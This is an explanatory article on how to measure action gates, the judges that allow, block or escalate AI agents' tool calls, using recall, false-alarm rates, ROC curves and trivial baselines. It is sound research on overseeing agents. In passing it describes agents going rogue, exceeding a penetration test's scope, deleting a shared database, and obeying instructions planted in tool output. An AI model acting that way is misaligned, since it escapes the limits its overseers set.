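# Evaluating classifiers that block or escalate nearly every agent action

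## What an action gate decides and how its errors are counted

An action gate is a classifier that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action takes effect. The agent is a language model that uses tools to send email, edit files, run shell commands or move money. To use a tool, the agent makes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The gate reads the request and allows it, blocks it, or escalates it to a person for a decision.

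In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) traces action gates back to execution monitors, which predate AI agents and stop a program before it breaks a rule. A counter can enforce some rules for agents, such as a daily cap on payments to one recipient. But a rule against emailing personal data to strangers depends on what counts as personal data, and a model that has to recognize it will sometimes be wrong.

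An action gate errs when it allows a violation, which is an action it should stop, or when it stops an authorized action, which it should allow. An operator can reduce missed violations as much as they like by making the gate stricter. A gate that stops every action misses no violations but is unusable, yet some common ways of reporting a gate's performance make it look excellent.

### The decision loop

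*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for agents that do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. The agent proposes a call. The harness, the software that runs the agent, holds the call and sends it with some context to a judge, here a cheaper language model. If the judge accepts the call, the harness executes it and adds the result to the agent's record, and the agent proposes its next step. If the judge rejects the call, the harness does not run it, tells the agent, and either asks for an alternative or brings in a person. The loop repeats until the agent stops.

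The judge usually computes a score for the proposed call, given what has happened so far. In Ray's notation, it flags the call when the score s is at least the threshold θ. A flag is any decision other than "allow", whether it blocks or escalates. Lowering θ can only add flags. Many gates built on language models answer only yes or no, without showing a score, and the wording of the prompt then determines how readily they flag calls. The first-stage filter in Claude Code's auto mode, the gate on Anthropic's coding agent, is instructed to "err on the side of blocking", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

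The score also depends on what information the judge receives. Scanning a subdomain is ordinary work if the client put it in scope and possibly a crime if not, but the call looks the same in both cases. When Caldwell and colleagues showed eight judge models only a general policy and the proposed call, the median judge caught about one violation in 200. With the user's request added, the judges caught between 60% and 94% of violations.

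Gates differ in what happens after they flag an action. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the reviewing model returns a reason with its decision, and a refused agent must find a safer path or stop and ask the user. Auto mode also sends refusals back to the agent, but it escalates to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The same gate may therefore block some calls and escalate others.

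### Gates that escalate when the agent is unsure

Some gates instead judge whether the agent's answer is likely to be right. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies agents that make a decision on someone's behalf, such as whether to approve a loan, and then either act on it or hand it over to that person. Either answer is allowed, and the right one is the answer the human would have given. The agent estimates the probability p that it is right and escalates when p falls below a threshold τ.

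The losses from escalations and wrong decisions determine the best τ. Suppose each escalation carries a loss of c in human time and each wrong decision a loss of w, with w larger than c. Acting then has an average loss of (1 − p)w and escalating a loss of c, so escalating is better whenever p < 1 − c/w. If w is four times c, the agent should escalate every case where it is less than 75% sure. This assumes that its estimates are calibrated, so that it is right three times in four when it puts its chances at 75%.

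An agent can be right about what an action will do without being authorized to take it. For example, it may be certain, and correct, that deleting a shared database will free the disk space the user asked for. A gate that tests only the agent's confidence would let the deletion through, while a gate that tests for violations should stop it. Either gate can be set to escalate every action, but as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out, an agent that always escalates never reduces anyone's workload. The usual measure for confidence-based gates is selective accuracy, the agent's accuracy on the cases it does not escalate. The counts that follow are for gates that test for violations.

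### Four outcomes on 10,000 calls

Counting errors requires labeling every call as either a violation or authorized. Violations are the positive class because they are what the gate is meant to detect. A violation that the gate flags is a true positive, and one that it allows is a false negative, or miss. An authorized call that the gate flags is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that it allows is a true negative.

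Five professional penetration testers labelled each of the 4,897 calls in *ScopeJudge*, and all five agreed on 88.1%. Any gate's error count therefore partly reflects the labellers' disagreement on the rest.

Now suppose that a group of agents proposes 10,000 calls, of which 100 are violations and 9,900 are authorized. The base rate, the share of all calls that are violations, is 1%. (In *ScopeJudge* it is 7.7%, but there the researchers built the tasks to tempt agents out of bounds. The 1% here is for ease of arithmetic and is not an estimate of anything.) Four more rates describe what a gate does with these calls:

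- Recall is the share of violations that the gate flags. One minus recall is the miss rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of authorized calls that the gate flags.
- The flag rate is the share of all calls that the gate flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged calls that are violations.

In this example, the denominator is 100 for recall and 9,900 for the false-positive rate. Much of the confusion about gates comes from forgetting how much larger the second number is.

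The always-block baseline flags every call, and the random-flag baseline flags 98% of calls at random. A useful gate catches 90 of the violations and raises 99 false alarms.

| Rule | Violations flagged | Authorized calls flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-block | 100 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Random flagging of 98% | about 98 of 100 | about 9,702 of 9,900 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 1% |
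| Useful gate | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 90% | 1% | 1.9% | 48% |

Ranking these rules by recall alone reverses their correct order. Always-block catches every violation, but it would do so even if the labels were shuffled, because it uses no information about the call. Its perfect recall is therefore not evidence that it can tell violations from authorized calls. Judging that also requires knowing what the gate did with the 9,900 authorized calls.

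In about 13% of runs, a gate that flags 98% of actions at random catches all 100 violations in the test set. If the test set held only 20 violations, the gate would catch them all in about two-thirds of runs. A gate can therefore score perfectly on a handful of violations while flagging at random.

### Precision and the base rate

For both baselines, precision equals the base rate. This holds for any rule that flags without regard to the label, since its flags are just a sample of the traffic. In general, with recall R, false-positive rate F and base rate b,

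precision = R·b / (R·b + F·(1 − b)).

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard made of 847 text patterns on records of coding agents, some of which go rogue partway through. The guard's recall was 86%, but recall alone does not determine precision. In the paper's larger test set, 8.1% of the runs are rogue. At that base rate, a hypothetical guard with the same recall would have a precision of about 60% if it flagged 5% of the harmless runs, but about 9% if it flagged 80% of them, compared with 8.1% for flagging runs at random.

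Low precision does not by itself make a gate bad, though, because precision also depends on how common violations are. If violations were ten times rarer in the 10,000-call example, the useful gate's precision would fall from 48% to about 8% without any change in the gate, which is still about 80 times the base rate. Precision measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another. One of the judges that Caldwell and colleagues recommend, GLM-5.2 given the user's request and the history of tool calls, caught 87% of violations at a precision of 0.50. Their figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. If violations made up 1% of traffic and the judge's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.11.

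### What counts as one action

All these rates depend on what the evaluator counts. Felicia and colleagues score whole runs, so a flag at any step counts toward ordinary recall. More than three-quarters of the pattern guard's alerts came on harmless steps, before anything had gone wrong. Their benchmark therefore measures timing separately.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. The average *ScopeJudge* run has 49 calls. If errors were independent, a gate with a 1% false-positive rate per call would interrupt about 39% of fully authorized runs of that length. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that the original design of its auditor, which checks calls against a plan of the task, flagged 26.5% of benign calls and 40.8% of benign tasks.

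A gate's flag rate also depends on whether the total includes actions the gate never reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch, and needed no review. The remaining 720 went to the reviewing model, which refused 7, or about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. A reviewer that refused all 720 would still have a flag rate of only 7.2% over all actions, so a low overall rate can hide a gate that blocks everything it reviews.

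### Blocking and escalating cost different things

Blocks and escalations both count as flags, but they burden different people. A false block can set the agent back slightly or make it fail the whole task. Anthropic says that a false block in auto mode usually leads to a single retry, after which the agent tends to find another way. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents under conversational attack, contains both cases. Under its Tool-Guard, 91.7% of the episodes with a block still reached a safe end. A checklist-based guard never approved an authorized call in 101 benign episodes, and 100 of those episodes failed. Counting false blocks is complicated because, as *TACT-Bench* notes, a block in a benign episode can be correct, for instance when the agent skipped a required confirmation and the call passes once the user has given it.

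If a reviewer spends half a minute on each request, a gate that escalates all 10,000 calls takes up 83 hours of the reviewer's time, compared with about an hour and a half for the useful gate's 189 flags. Caldwell and colleagues worry about approval fatigue, where reviewers get used to clicking "yes" because most requests are harmless. Fatigue also matters for recall. Unlike a blocked call, an escalated violation runs if the reviewer approves it, but recall as defined here still counts it as caught.

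Evaluators should report blocks and escalations separately. In the least-privilege study, the auditor blocked 56 benign calls and raised milder scope flags on another 17. Reporting only the total of 73 would hide how many benign calls the auditor stopped outright.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, to show that the information available to a gate determines the lowest false-positive rate that any rule using it can reach at each miss rate. A gate's ROC curve plots the pairs of error rates it reaches as its threshold changes. The lemma does not determine the error rates of any particular gate.

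Calibration can guarantee a limit on a gate's expected miss rate. The operator takes a sample of known violations and picks a threshold that keeps expected misses below a target, provided future violations resemble the sample. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and Ray notes that the procedure can end up blocking every action.

Tests on stored cases measure both error rates. Researchers save the calls that agents proposed, label them, and run gates over the record repeatedly. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) rescored saved outputs from a guard that grades its responses by level, without running a model again. The original rule blocked only at level 4. Blocking from level 2 upward cut the rate of successful attacks under the initial guard from 19.63% to 3.18%, but raised the share of benign episodes blocked from 3.55% to 14.58%.

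A stored record cannot show what the agent would have done after a block. Ray constructs two systems that have identical judge scores and behave identically when no gate is present. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes another violation. Only rerunning the agent with the gate in its loop can distinguish the two systems or measure how much work the gate prevents the agent from finishing.

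Deployed gates handle real traffic and have real reviewers, so researchers can use them to measure how often people are interrupted and how they respond. Recall is much harder to measure this way, because serious violations are rare in ordinary use and nobody labels the ones the gate misses. Trębacz and colleagues measured approval rates on OpenAI's internal traffic but relied largely on synthetic cases for recall, because that traffic contains too few of the dangerous situations they wanted to test.

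## How the threshold trades recall against false alarms

### Lowering the threshold from top to bottom

The earlier example had 10,000 calls, 100 of them violations. If a judge scores each call 90, 70, 50, 30 or 10, the gate flags nothing when the threshold is above 90. Each time the threshold drops to the next score, the gate also flags the calls with that score.

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Authorized calls flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Flag rate |
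|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 60 | 99 | 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 70 | 85 | 990 | 85% | 10% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 95 | 2,970 | 95% | 30% | 30.7% |
| 30 | 99 | 5,940 | 99% | 60% | 60.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 9,900 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold only adds flags, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall. Each row's pair of rates is an operating point. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that a grader has no single level of quality apart from its operating point, and the table shows why. Lowering this judge's threshold from 90 to 30 reduces missed violations from 40% to 1%, but the judge goes from stopping almost no legitimate work to stopping most of it.

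The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) defines it as the line that joins the points, running from (0, 0), where the gate flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen authorized call, with ties counting half. The five-score judge has an AUROC of about 0.94.

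Every scorer's curve ends at (1, 1). A program that gives every call a score of 50 flags nothing if the threshold is above 50 and everything otherwise, so it has only two operating points. The line between them is the diagonal, where recall equals the false-positive rate, and the area under it is 0.5. Varied scores also produce this diagonal if violations and authorized calls receive each score at the same rate. *Robust and flexible inference for the covariate-specific ROC curve* (2020) calls a medical test of this kind noninformative.

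Perfect recall was just as easy to achieve in CodeProbe, Jarmak's tool for scoring coding agents on how well they find relevant files. For one day, the tool had a reward based on recall, and an agent could earn a perfect 1.0 by returning the entire repository.

### What a flag rate near 100% implies

The flag rate is a weighted average of the two rates on the curve. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) writes a test's recall and false-positive rate in terms of the share of patients it flags. Rearranging those formulas, with base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F, gives

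flag rate = b·R + (1 − b)·F.

Rearranging again gives F = flag rate − b·(R − F). Since R and F both lie between 0 and 1, the false-positive rate F differs from the flag rate by at most the base rate b.

If 1% of calls are violations and a gate flags 98% of calls, its false-positive rate is between about 98% and 99%, whatever its recall. An operator who knows that violations are rare can work this out without labeling any calls, as long as the flag rate is measured over the calls the gate reviews.

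When violations are common, a gate's overall flag rate is a poor guide to its false-alarm rate. If half the calls in a test set are violations, a 60% flag rate could mean that the gate catches every violation and flags 20% of authorized calls. It could also mean that the gate flags 60% of each class, which is no better than chance. Test sets built around attacks often have a high proportion of violations, so a high flag rate on one of them isn't alarming without separate rates for violations and authorized calls.

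### How much signal 99% recall demands

A gate can have a false-positive rate of 90% even when its scores are informative. The standard model of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of stimulus apart, shows the size of the problem. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) collects the model's formulas.

In the simplest version, the scores of authorized calls and the scores of violations each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but violations have a higher mean. The distance between the means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It equals z(recall) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. A McMaster University page on the method gives an example with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 10%, which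 puts the means 1.96 standard deviations apart.

An operator who requires a given recall can turn the formula round:

false-positive rate = Φ(z(recall) − d′),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Suppose the operator wants 99% recall and the means are 1 standard deviation apart. To catch 99% of violations, the threshold must sit 2.33 standard deviations below their mean. That is 1.33 below the mean for authorized calls, and 91% of authorized calls score higher than that. The AUROC in this model is Φ(d′/√2), a conversion that the online *d' Calculator* also uses.

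| Distance between means | AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% recall | At 99% recall | At 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.92 | 24% | 63% | 86% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.98 | 4% | 25% | 54% |

The scorer in the top row ranks a violation above an authorized call about three times in four, so it has some signal. But at 99% recall and a base rate of 1%, it flags about 9,085 of 10,000 calls, and only 1.1% of those flags are violations. Its output is almost the same as that of a rule that blocks every call. Even the scorer with an AUROC of 0.98 raises about 2,480 false alarms to catch 99 violations. For 99% recall with a 1% false-positive rate, the mean scores of violations and authorized calls would have to be 4.65 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9995.

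Requirements this strict can come up in long tasks. Suppose an agent proposes 20 violations in a row and the operator accepts at most a 10% chance that any of them gets through. If misses are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − β)^20, where β is the miss rate per call, so β can be no higher than about 0.5%. Ray simulated a judge with means 2.5 standard deviations apart, which is an AUROC of about 0.96. Under the model, such a judge would flag about 52% of authorized calls at that miss rate.

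Real judges' scores aren't exactly normally distributed, but the normal model is roughly right in the one case where it is easy to check. Ray had 23 judges score 97 user requests and 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's data is meant to redirect the agent. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, had an AUROC of 0.813, from which the normal model predicts a false-positive rate of about 86% at 99% recall. Ray measured 78% at that recall, with an interval from 66% to 90%, though this is a rough check because it includes only 35 violations.

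### Scores without signal and thresholds in the wrong place

When a gate flags nearly everything, either its scores contain no information about which calls are violations, or the scores are informative and the threshold is too low. Raising the threshold can fix only the second problem. If the scores are uninformative, a higher threshold reduces the number of flags, but recall falls just as fast, so a gate that flags 10% of authorized calls will also catch only 10% of violations. If the scores are informative, a higher threshold can remove most of the false alarms while losing much less recall.

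Ray tested four sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, as judges on 60 labeled tool calls, and calibrated each judge's threshold to several target miss rates. The judge with 0.5 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.53, which on 60 calls is indistinguishable from chance. It blocked every authorized call whether the target miss rate was 5% or 30%.

The 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUROC of 0.92. With a target miss rate of 10%, it blocked 58% of authorized calls, and someone who saw only that figure might have discarded it. With a 20% target, it blocked 15%, while its actual miss rate rose from 6.9% to 11.8%. These are averages over many splits of a tiny dataset, so the exact numbers are not reliable. But the higher target greatly reduced false alarms while lowering recall by about 5 percentage points, and no threshold could have achieved that tradeoff with the smaller judge.

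An evaluator can find out which problem a gate has by sweeping the threshold. This requires the gate's raw scores on a labeled sample that contains both violations and authorized calls. The evaluator computes recall and the false-positive rate at every distinct score, as in the table for the five-score judge, and marks the gate's current operating point. If the two rates stay close together at every threshold, the scores carry no usable signal, and the judge needs better information or needs replacing. If the curve rises well above the diagonal but the gate operates near (1, 1), the problem is the threshold. For example, moving the five-score judge's threshold from 30 to 70 would cut false alarms from 5,940 to 990 and let 14 more violations through.

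Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed violation does. If the operator needs at least 99% recall, the sweep will show that the five-score judge can't reach it with fewer than 5,940 false alarms. In that case the threshold has to stay where it is, and the scores have some signal but not enough to avoid those false alarms.

Small samples make a classifier's measured performance imprecise. With 35 violations and 97 authorized calls, as in Ray's AgentDojo test, a scorer with no signal would have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples. Choosing the best-looking threshold and reporting its error rates on the same small set also makes the gate look better than it is, so Jarmak recommends using one dataset to choose the threshold and another to measure its error rates.

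A sweep can also show that moving the threshold won't help. Language models asked for a number tend to reuse a few values, and a gate can't separate calls that have the same score. Ray ran the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and 176 benign agent tasks. It missed 1% of the harmful tasks and blocked 61% of the benign ones, whether the target miss rate was 10%, 20% or 30%. This implies that close to 30% of the harmful tasks, or more, share one low score, so any threshold above that score would miss them all.

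### Judges that answer only yes or no

A judge that returns a bare verdict has no scores to sweep. It gives one operating point, and its ROC curve consists of two straight segments, from (0, 0) to that point and from there to (1, 1). With false-positive rate F and recall R, the area under the first segment is F·R/2 and the area under the second is (1 − F)(R + 1)/2. The sum simplifies to

area = (1 + R − F)/2,

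which is the mean of R and 1 − F, known as balanced accuracy.

Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". In Ray's tests, it caught 85% of violations among the 60 labeled tool calls and blocked 9% of the authorized ones, for an area under the ROC curve of 0.88. On AgentDojo, it caught 54% and blocked 10%, for an area of 0.72. Ray attributes the drop to the model's training on categories of harmful content, which overlap only partly with the actions an agent isn't authorized to take.

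These areas aren't comparable with the AUROC of a judge that gives scores, because they depend on the judge's threshold for answering "yes". The five-score judge has an AUROC of 0.94. If the same judge gave only yes-or-no answers, with "yes" for scores of 70 or above, its area would be 0.875. With a threshold of 30, the area would be about 0.70, and with a threshold of 10, it would be exactly 0.5.

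When a yes/no judge flags almost everything, its verdicts alone don't show whether the threshold is bad or the judge has no signal, since either would put it near (1, 1). One remedy is to have the judge give a score. With Ray's prompt, the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 100 for how likely the action is to violate a policy, and the gate applies the threshold. Another remedy is to reword the prompt so that the judge flags less readily, then measure recall and the false-alarm rate again. If the new point lies clearly above the diagonal, the judge can distinguish violations from other actions, and the first prompt was making it flag too readily.

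### The best any rule can do with the same information

Changing the threshold only moves the gate to another point on its curve of recall against false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson lemma is about whether a different rule could get above that curve, and the five-score judge shows how the lemma works.

Among violations, 60% scored 90, compared with 1% of authorized calls, so that score is 60 times as common among violations. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is about 2.8 for a score of 70 (25% against 9%), 0.5 for 50, 0.13 for 30 and 0.025 for 10. Flagging the calls with the highest ratio first catches the most violations per false alarm. If the operator wants exactly 90% recall, the best rule flags every call scoring 70 or more and a random half of those scoring 50, which gives a false-positive rate of 20%. Any other way of reaching 90% recall from these scores adds false alarms because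 it replaces some higher-ratio calls with lower-ratio ones.

Ray states the result for action gates. For a fixed set of information available to the gate before the action runs, the frontier at β is the lowest false-positive rate of any rule, including randomized rules, that uses only this information and misses at most a share β of violations. A likelihood-ratio test achieves this rate. Combining several judges or wrapping them in extra logic can't get a lower rate at the same β if they all work from the same information. The theorem assumes that the gate's decisions don't change what the agent proposes, so it covers a single decision and not a whole session.

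A threshold on the score gives the best result those scores allow only if higher scores always go with higher likelihood ratios. This condition can fail with Ray's code, for example, because it gives 50 out of 100 to any refusal or answer it can't parse. If a judge refused to discuss violations more often than ordinary calls, a call scored 50 might be more suspicious than one scored 70, and the best rule would flag the 50s first.

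The information a judge receives limits how well it can trade recall against false alarms, and a particular judge may fall well short of that limit. Ray showed this with 123 pairs of tool calls in which the call and the wording of the instruction were identical. In one member of each pair the instruction came from the user, who can authorize the call, and in the other it came from tool output, which can't. A judge shown only the call can do no better than chance, because the two calls are the same. Ray then gave three judges the source of the instruction as well. The 0.5-billion-parameter judge still gave both members the same score in all 123 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorized member higher in 15 pairs and tied on the rest, while the 7-billion-parameter judge scored it higher in 116.

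There are two ways to improve on a gate's current curve. A better judge can get closer to the frontier for the information it already has, as the 7-billion model did. Richer information can move the frontier itself, and it can never make the best achievable rule worse. Ray adds that a fixed prompt may still do worse with more context, because the judge won't necessarily use the extra text well. Caldwell and colleagues saw a large gain in recall when they added the user's request, which suggests that missing information is often the main obstacle for gates.

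### Why AUROC does not fix an operating point

AUROC depends only on how a judge ranks calls, so any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves it unchanged. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this as one of AUROC's advantages, but it is also a limitation for a deployed gate. If a judge scores every authorized call between 80 and 90 and every violation between 91 and 100, its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but with the threshold at 50 it flags every call.

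Even with a well-chosen threshold, judges with the same AUROC can have very different false-alarm rates at the recall an operator needs. Suppose a judge separates 98% of violations perfectly but gives the other 2% scores indistinguishable from those of authorized calls. Its AUROC is 0.99. To reach 99% recall, the gate must catch half of that 2%, which requires flagging half of all authorized calls. In the normal model, a judge with the same AUROC would flag about 17%.

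Such blind spots are plausible in practice. Some attacker goals in AgentDojo read like ordinary requests, and their text doesn't show where they came from. When a gate must have high recall, its false-positive rate depends mostly on the violations that are hardest for its judge to detect, and these barely affect the AUROC.

Ray measured several judges with matching AUROCs and different ROC curves. On AgentDojo, three judges had AUROCs near 0.81, but their curves differed visibly at low false-positive rates. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B and Cohere's Command A all had an AUROC of 0.92. With thresholds set for a 10% miss rate, they missed 7% to 8% of the violations. Llama blocked 25% of the authorized instructions, Command A 54% and Gemma 56%. The test had only 17 authorized instructions, so some of that spread is noise, but the AUROC would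 not have helped predict any of the three false-alarm rates.

Jarmak suggests limiting false alarms to what reviewers can handle and reporting the grader's recall at that limit. Ray likewise wants targets stated as operating points, for example a miss rate of at most 5% with at most 10% of authorized actions blocked. The five-score judge fails that target because at 95% recall it flags 30% of authorized calls.

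## Which metrics and baselines expose a gate that does not discriminate

A good score on a metric is evidence that a gate discriminates only if rules that ignore the call score badly. An evaluator can check this on paper by calculating the score for always blocking, flagging at random, and always allowing, which is the same as running the agent without a gate.

### What each metric gives to rules that ignore the call

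In this table, b is the share of the test set that consists of violations, and q is the share of calls that the random rule flags. The random rule's values are long-run averages, so results from a single run will vary around them.

| Metric | Always-block | Always-allow | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | b | 1 − b | qb + (1 − q)(1 − b) |
| Recall | 1 | 0 | q |
| Precision | b | undefined | b |
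| F1 | 2b/(1 + b) | 0 | 2qb/(q + b) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | undefined, set to 0 | undefined, set to 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | b | b | b |

Accuracy is the share of all calls that the rule handles correctly. Always-block is correct only on the violations, so its accuracy is b, while always-allow is correct only on the authorized calls, so its accuracy is 1 − b.

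F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. If a fraction b of N calls should be flagged, always-block has bN true positives, (1 − b)N false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). Flagging a random fraction q of calls gives an F1 of 2qb/(q + b), which rises with q. Among rules that ignore the call, the one that flags the most therefore gets the highest F1.

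Youden's J is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is zero for all three rules because each flags violations and authorized calls at the same rate. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so it carries the same information on a different scale.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between flags and labels when both are coded as 0 or 1. With flag rate f, it works out as

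MCC = J · √(b(1 − b) / (f(1 − f))).

A rule that flags everything has f = 1, so the MCC formula divides zero by zero. Evaluators set the result to 0 by convention. A reported MCC of exactly 0 is worth checking, because the gate may have given every call the same answer.

Always-block gives every action the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each threshold, has one point, at recall 1 and precision b, where b is the base rate. The area under the curve is b if the software adds up precision in steps (the "average precision" method), but (1 + b)/2 if it draws a straight line to that point from recall 0 and precision 1. At a base rate of 1%, the straight line gives 0.505 instead of 0.01, which could be mistaken for a respectable result.

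### How a test set full of violations flatters a useless gate

Accuracy, precision, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve all depend on b, which whoever builds the test set chooses. The next table compares always-block with a discriminating gate that catches 80% of violations and flags 5% of authorized calls.

| Violations in the test set | Accuracy, always-block | Accuracy, the gate | F1, always-block | F1, the gate |
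|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In the bottom row, always-block has a higher F1 than the gate. On 1,000 calls, 800 of them violations, the gate misses 160 violations and raises 10 false alarms, while always-block misses none and raises 200. F1 depends only on the ratio of errors to true positives, which is 200 to 800 (0.25) for always-block and 170 to 640 (about 0.27) for the gate. F1 doesn't count the 190 authorized calls that the gate lets through, because true negatives don't appear in the formula. J is 0.75 for the gate and 0 for always-block in every row.

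The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the class mix. The five-score judge from the previous section has an AUROC of about 0.94 whatever the mix, but its average precision is 0.25 when 1% of calls are violations and 0.92 when half are. An average precision of 0.8 could therefore come from an excellent judge or, on a test set with 80% violations, from one that gives every call the same score. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* (2026) criticizes F1 and MCC for a related reason. Both depend on the class mix, but a single value doesn't show how the score would change with a different mix.

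On a test set made up entirely of attacks, a gate that always blocks has perfect accuracy, recall, precision and F1, while J and AUROC are undefined because there are no authorized calls to compare with. Jarmak describes the same problem for two graders that answer "pass" on every item. They agree 100% of the time, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is undefined.

A violation-rich test set is still useful because it provides enough violations to measure recall. Recall and the false-positive rate can be measured on any mix of violations and benign calls, but accuracy, precision and F1 do not carry over to traffic with a different base rate. An evaluator can use recall and the false-positive rate to recompute precision for the real base rate with the formula given earlier, provided the test calls resemble the deployed ones within each class.

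### Finley's tornado forecasts

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how meteorologists had this argument in 1884. From March to May of that year, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" twice a day for 18 districts. The pooled results contain 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, an accuracy of 96.6%.

Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. That constant forecast is the equivalent of always-allow, and it scored well because tornadoes were rare. On a test set where violations are common, always-block is the trivial baseline that scores well.

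Gilbert proposed scoring hits as a share of all the occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred. For Finley this gives 28/123, or 0.23. F1 rescales the same ratio, giving Finley 0.37, and ranks forecasters in the same order. Gilbert also saw the ratio's weakness, writing that it could be "larger or smaller according as the phenomena foretold are normally frequent or rare". He then subtracted the hits expected from random forecasting, which lowered Finley's result to 0.216.

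Later in 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce responded with a score equal to recall minus the false-positive rate. He imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the predictions and that a random one, who says "tornado" at rate q, makes the rest. Recall is then i + (1 − i)q, because the infallible forecaster catches every tornado it handles. The false-positive rate is (1 − i)q, since only the random forecaster raises false alarms. The score is therefore i. Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

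Peirce's model is useful for interpreting the results of a gate that flags most calls. The scorer from the previous section needed a 91% false-positive rate to reach 99% recall, so its J is 0.08. In Peirce's model, this corresponds to an infallible judge handling 8% of the calls and a rule that flags about 99% of calls at random handling the other 92%.

Later researchers repeatedly reinvented Peirce's index. Murphy names two rediscoveries in meteorology, by Kuipers and by Flueck. In medicine, the statistician W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 as a measure of diagnostic tests. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* defines Youden's index as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals Peirce's recall minus the false-positive rate, because sensitivity is recall and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. *Peirce, Youden, and Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*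 (Baker and Kramer, 2007) connects the two names. MCC dates back to the same dispute. M. H. Doolittle's index of 1885 is the square of MCC, so his value of 0.142 for Finley implies an MCC of about 0.38.

### When a miss costs far more than a false alarm

J, MCC and AUROC can show that a gate barely discriminates, but flagging nearly everything may still be sensible if a false block causes only one retry and a miss could delete a production database. Murphy reports that Nichols argued in 1890 that the more valuable a correct weather warning is relative to the harm of a wrong one, the less probable the event needs to be to justify the warning. A probability high enough for a tornado warning might be too low for an ordinary forecast.

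Decision theory turns this into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a call is a violation, c_FP the cost of flagging an authorized call, and c_FN the extra loss from allowing a violation instead of stopping it. Allowing the call has an expected cost of p·c_FN, and flagging it costs (1 − p)·c_FP on average. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This is the Bayes threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same expression for doctors, with the loss from treating a healthy patient in place of c_FP and the profit from treating a sick one in place of c_FN. If a miss is as bad as four false blocks, the gate should flag calls that are more than 20% likely to be violations. If a miss is as bad as 99 false blocks, the threshold falls to 1%.

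A judge with no signal can only assign every call the base rate, so it should flag all calls or none. At a base rate of 1%, blocking every call is better than allowing every call only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false block. The break-even ratio is (1 − b)/b, where b is the base rate. It is about 12 at the 7.7% base rate of *ScopeJudge*. At a base rate of 80%, blocking every call is better even if a miss is only a third as bad as a false block.

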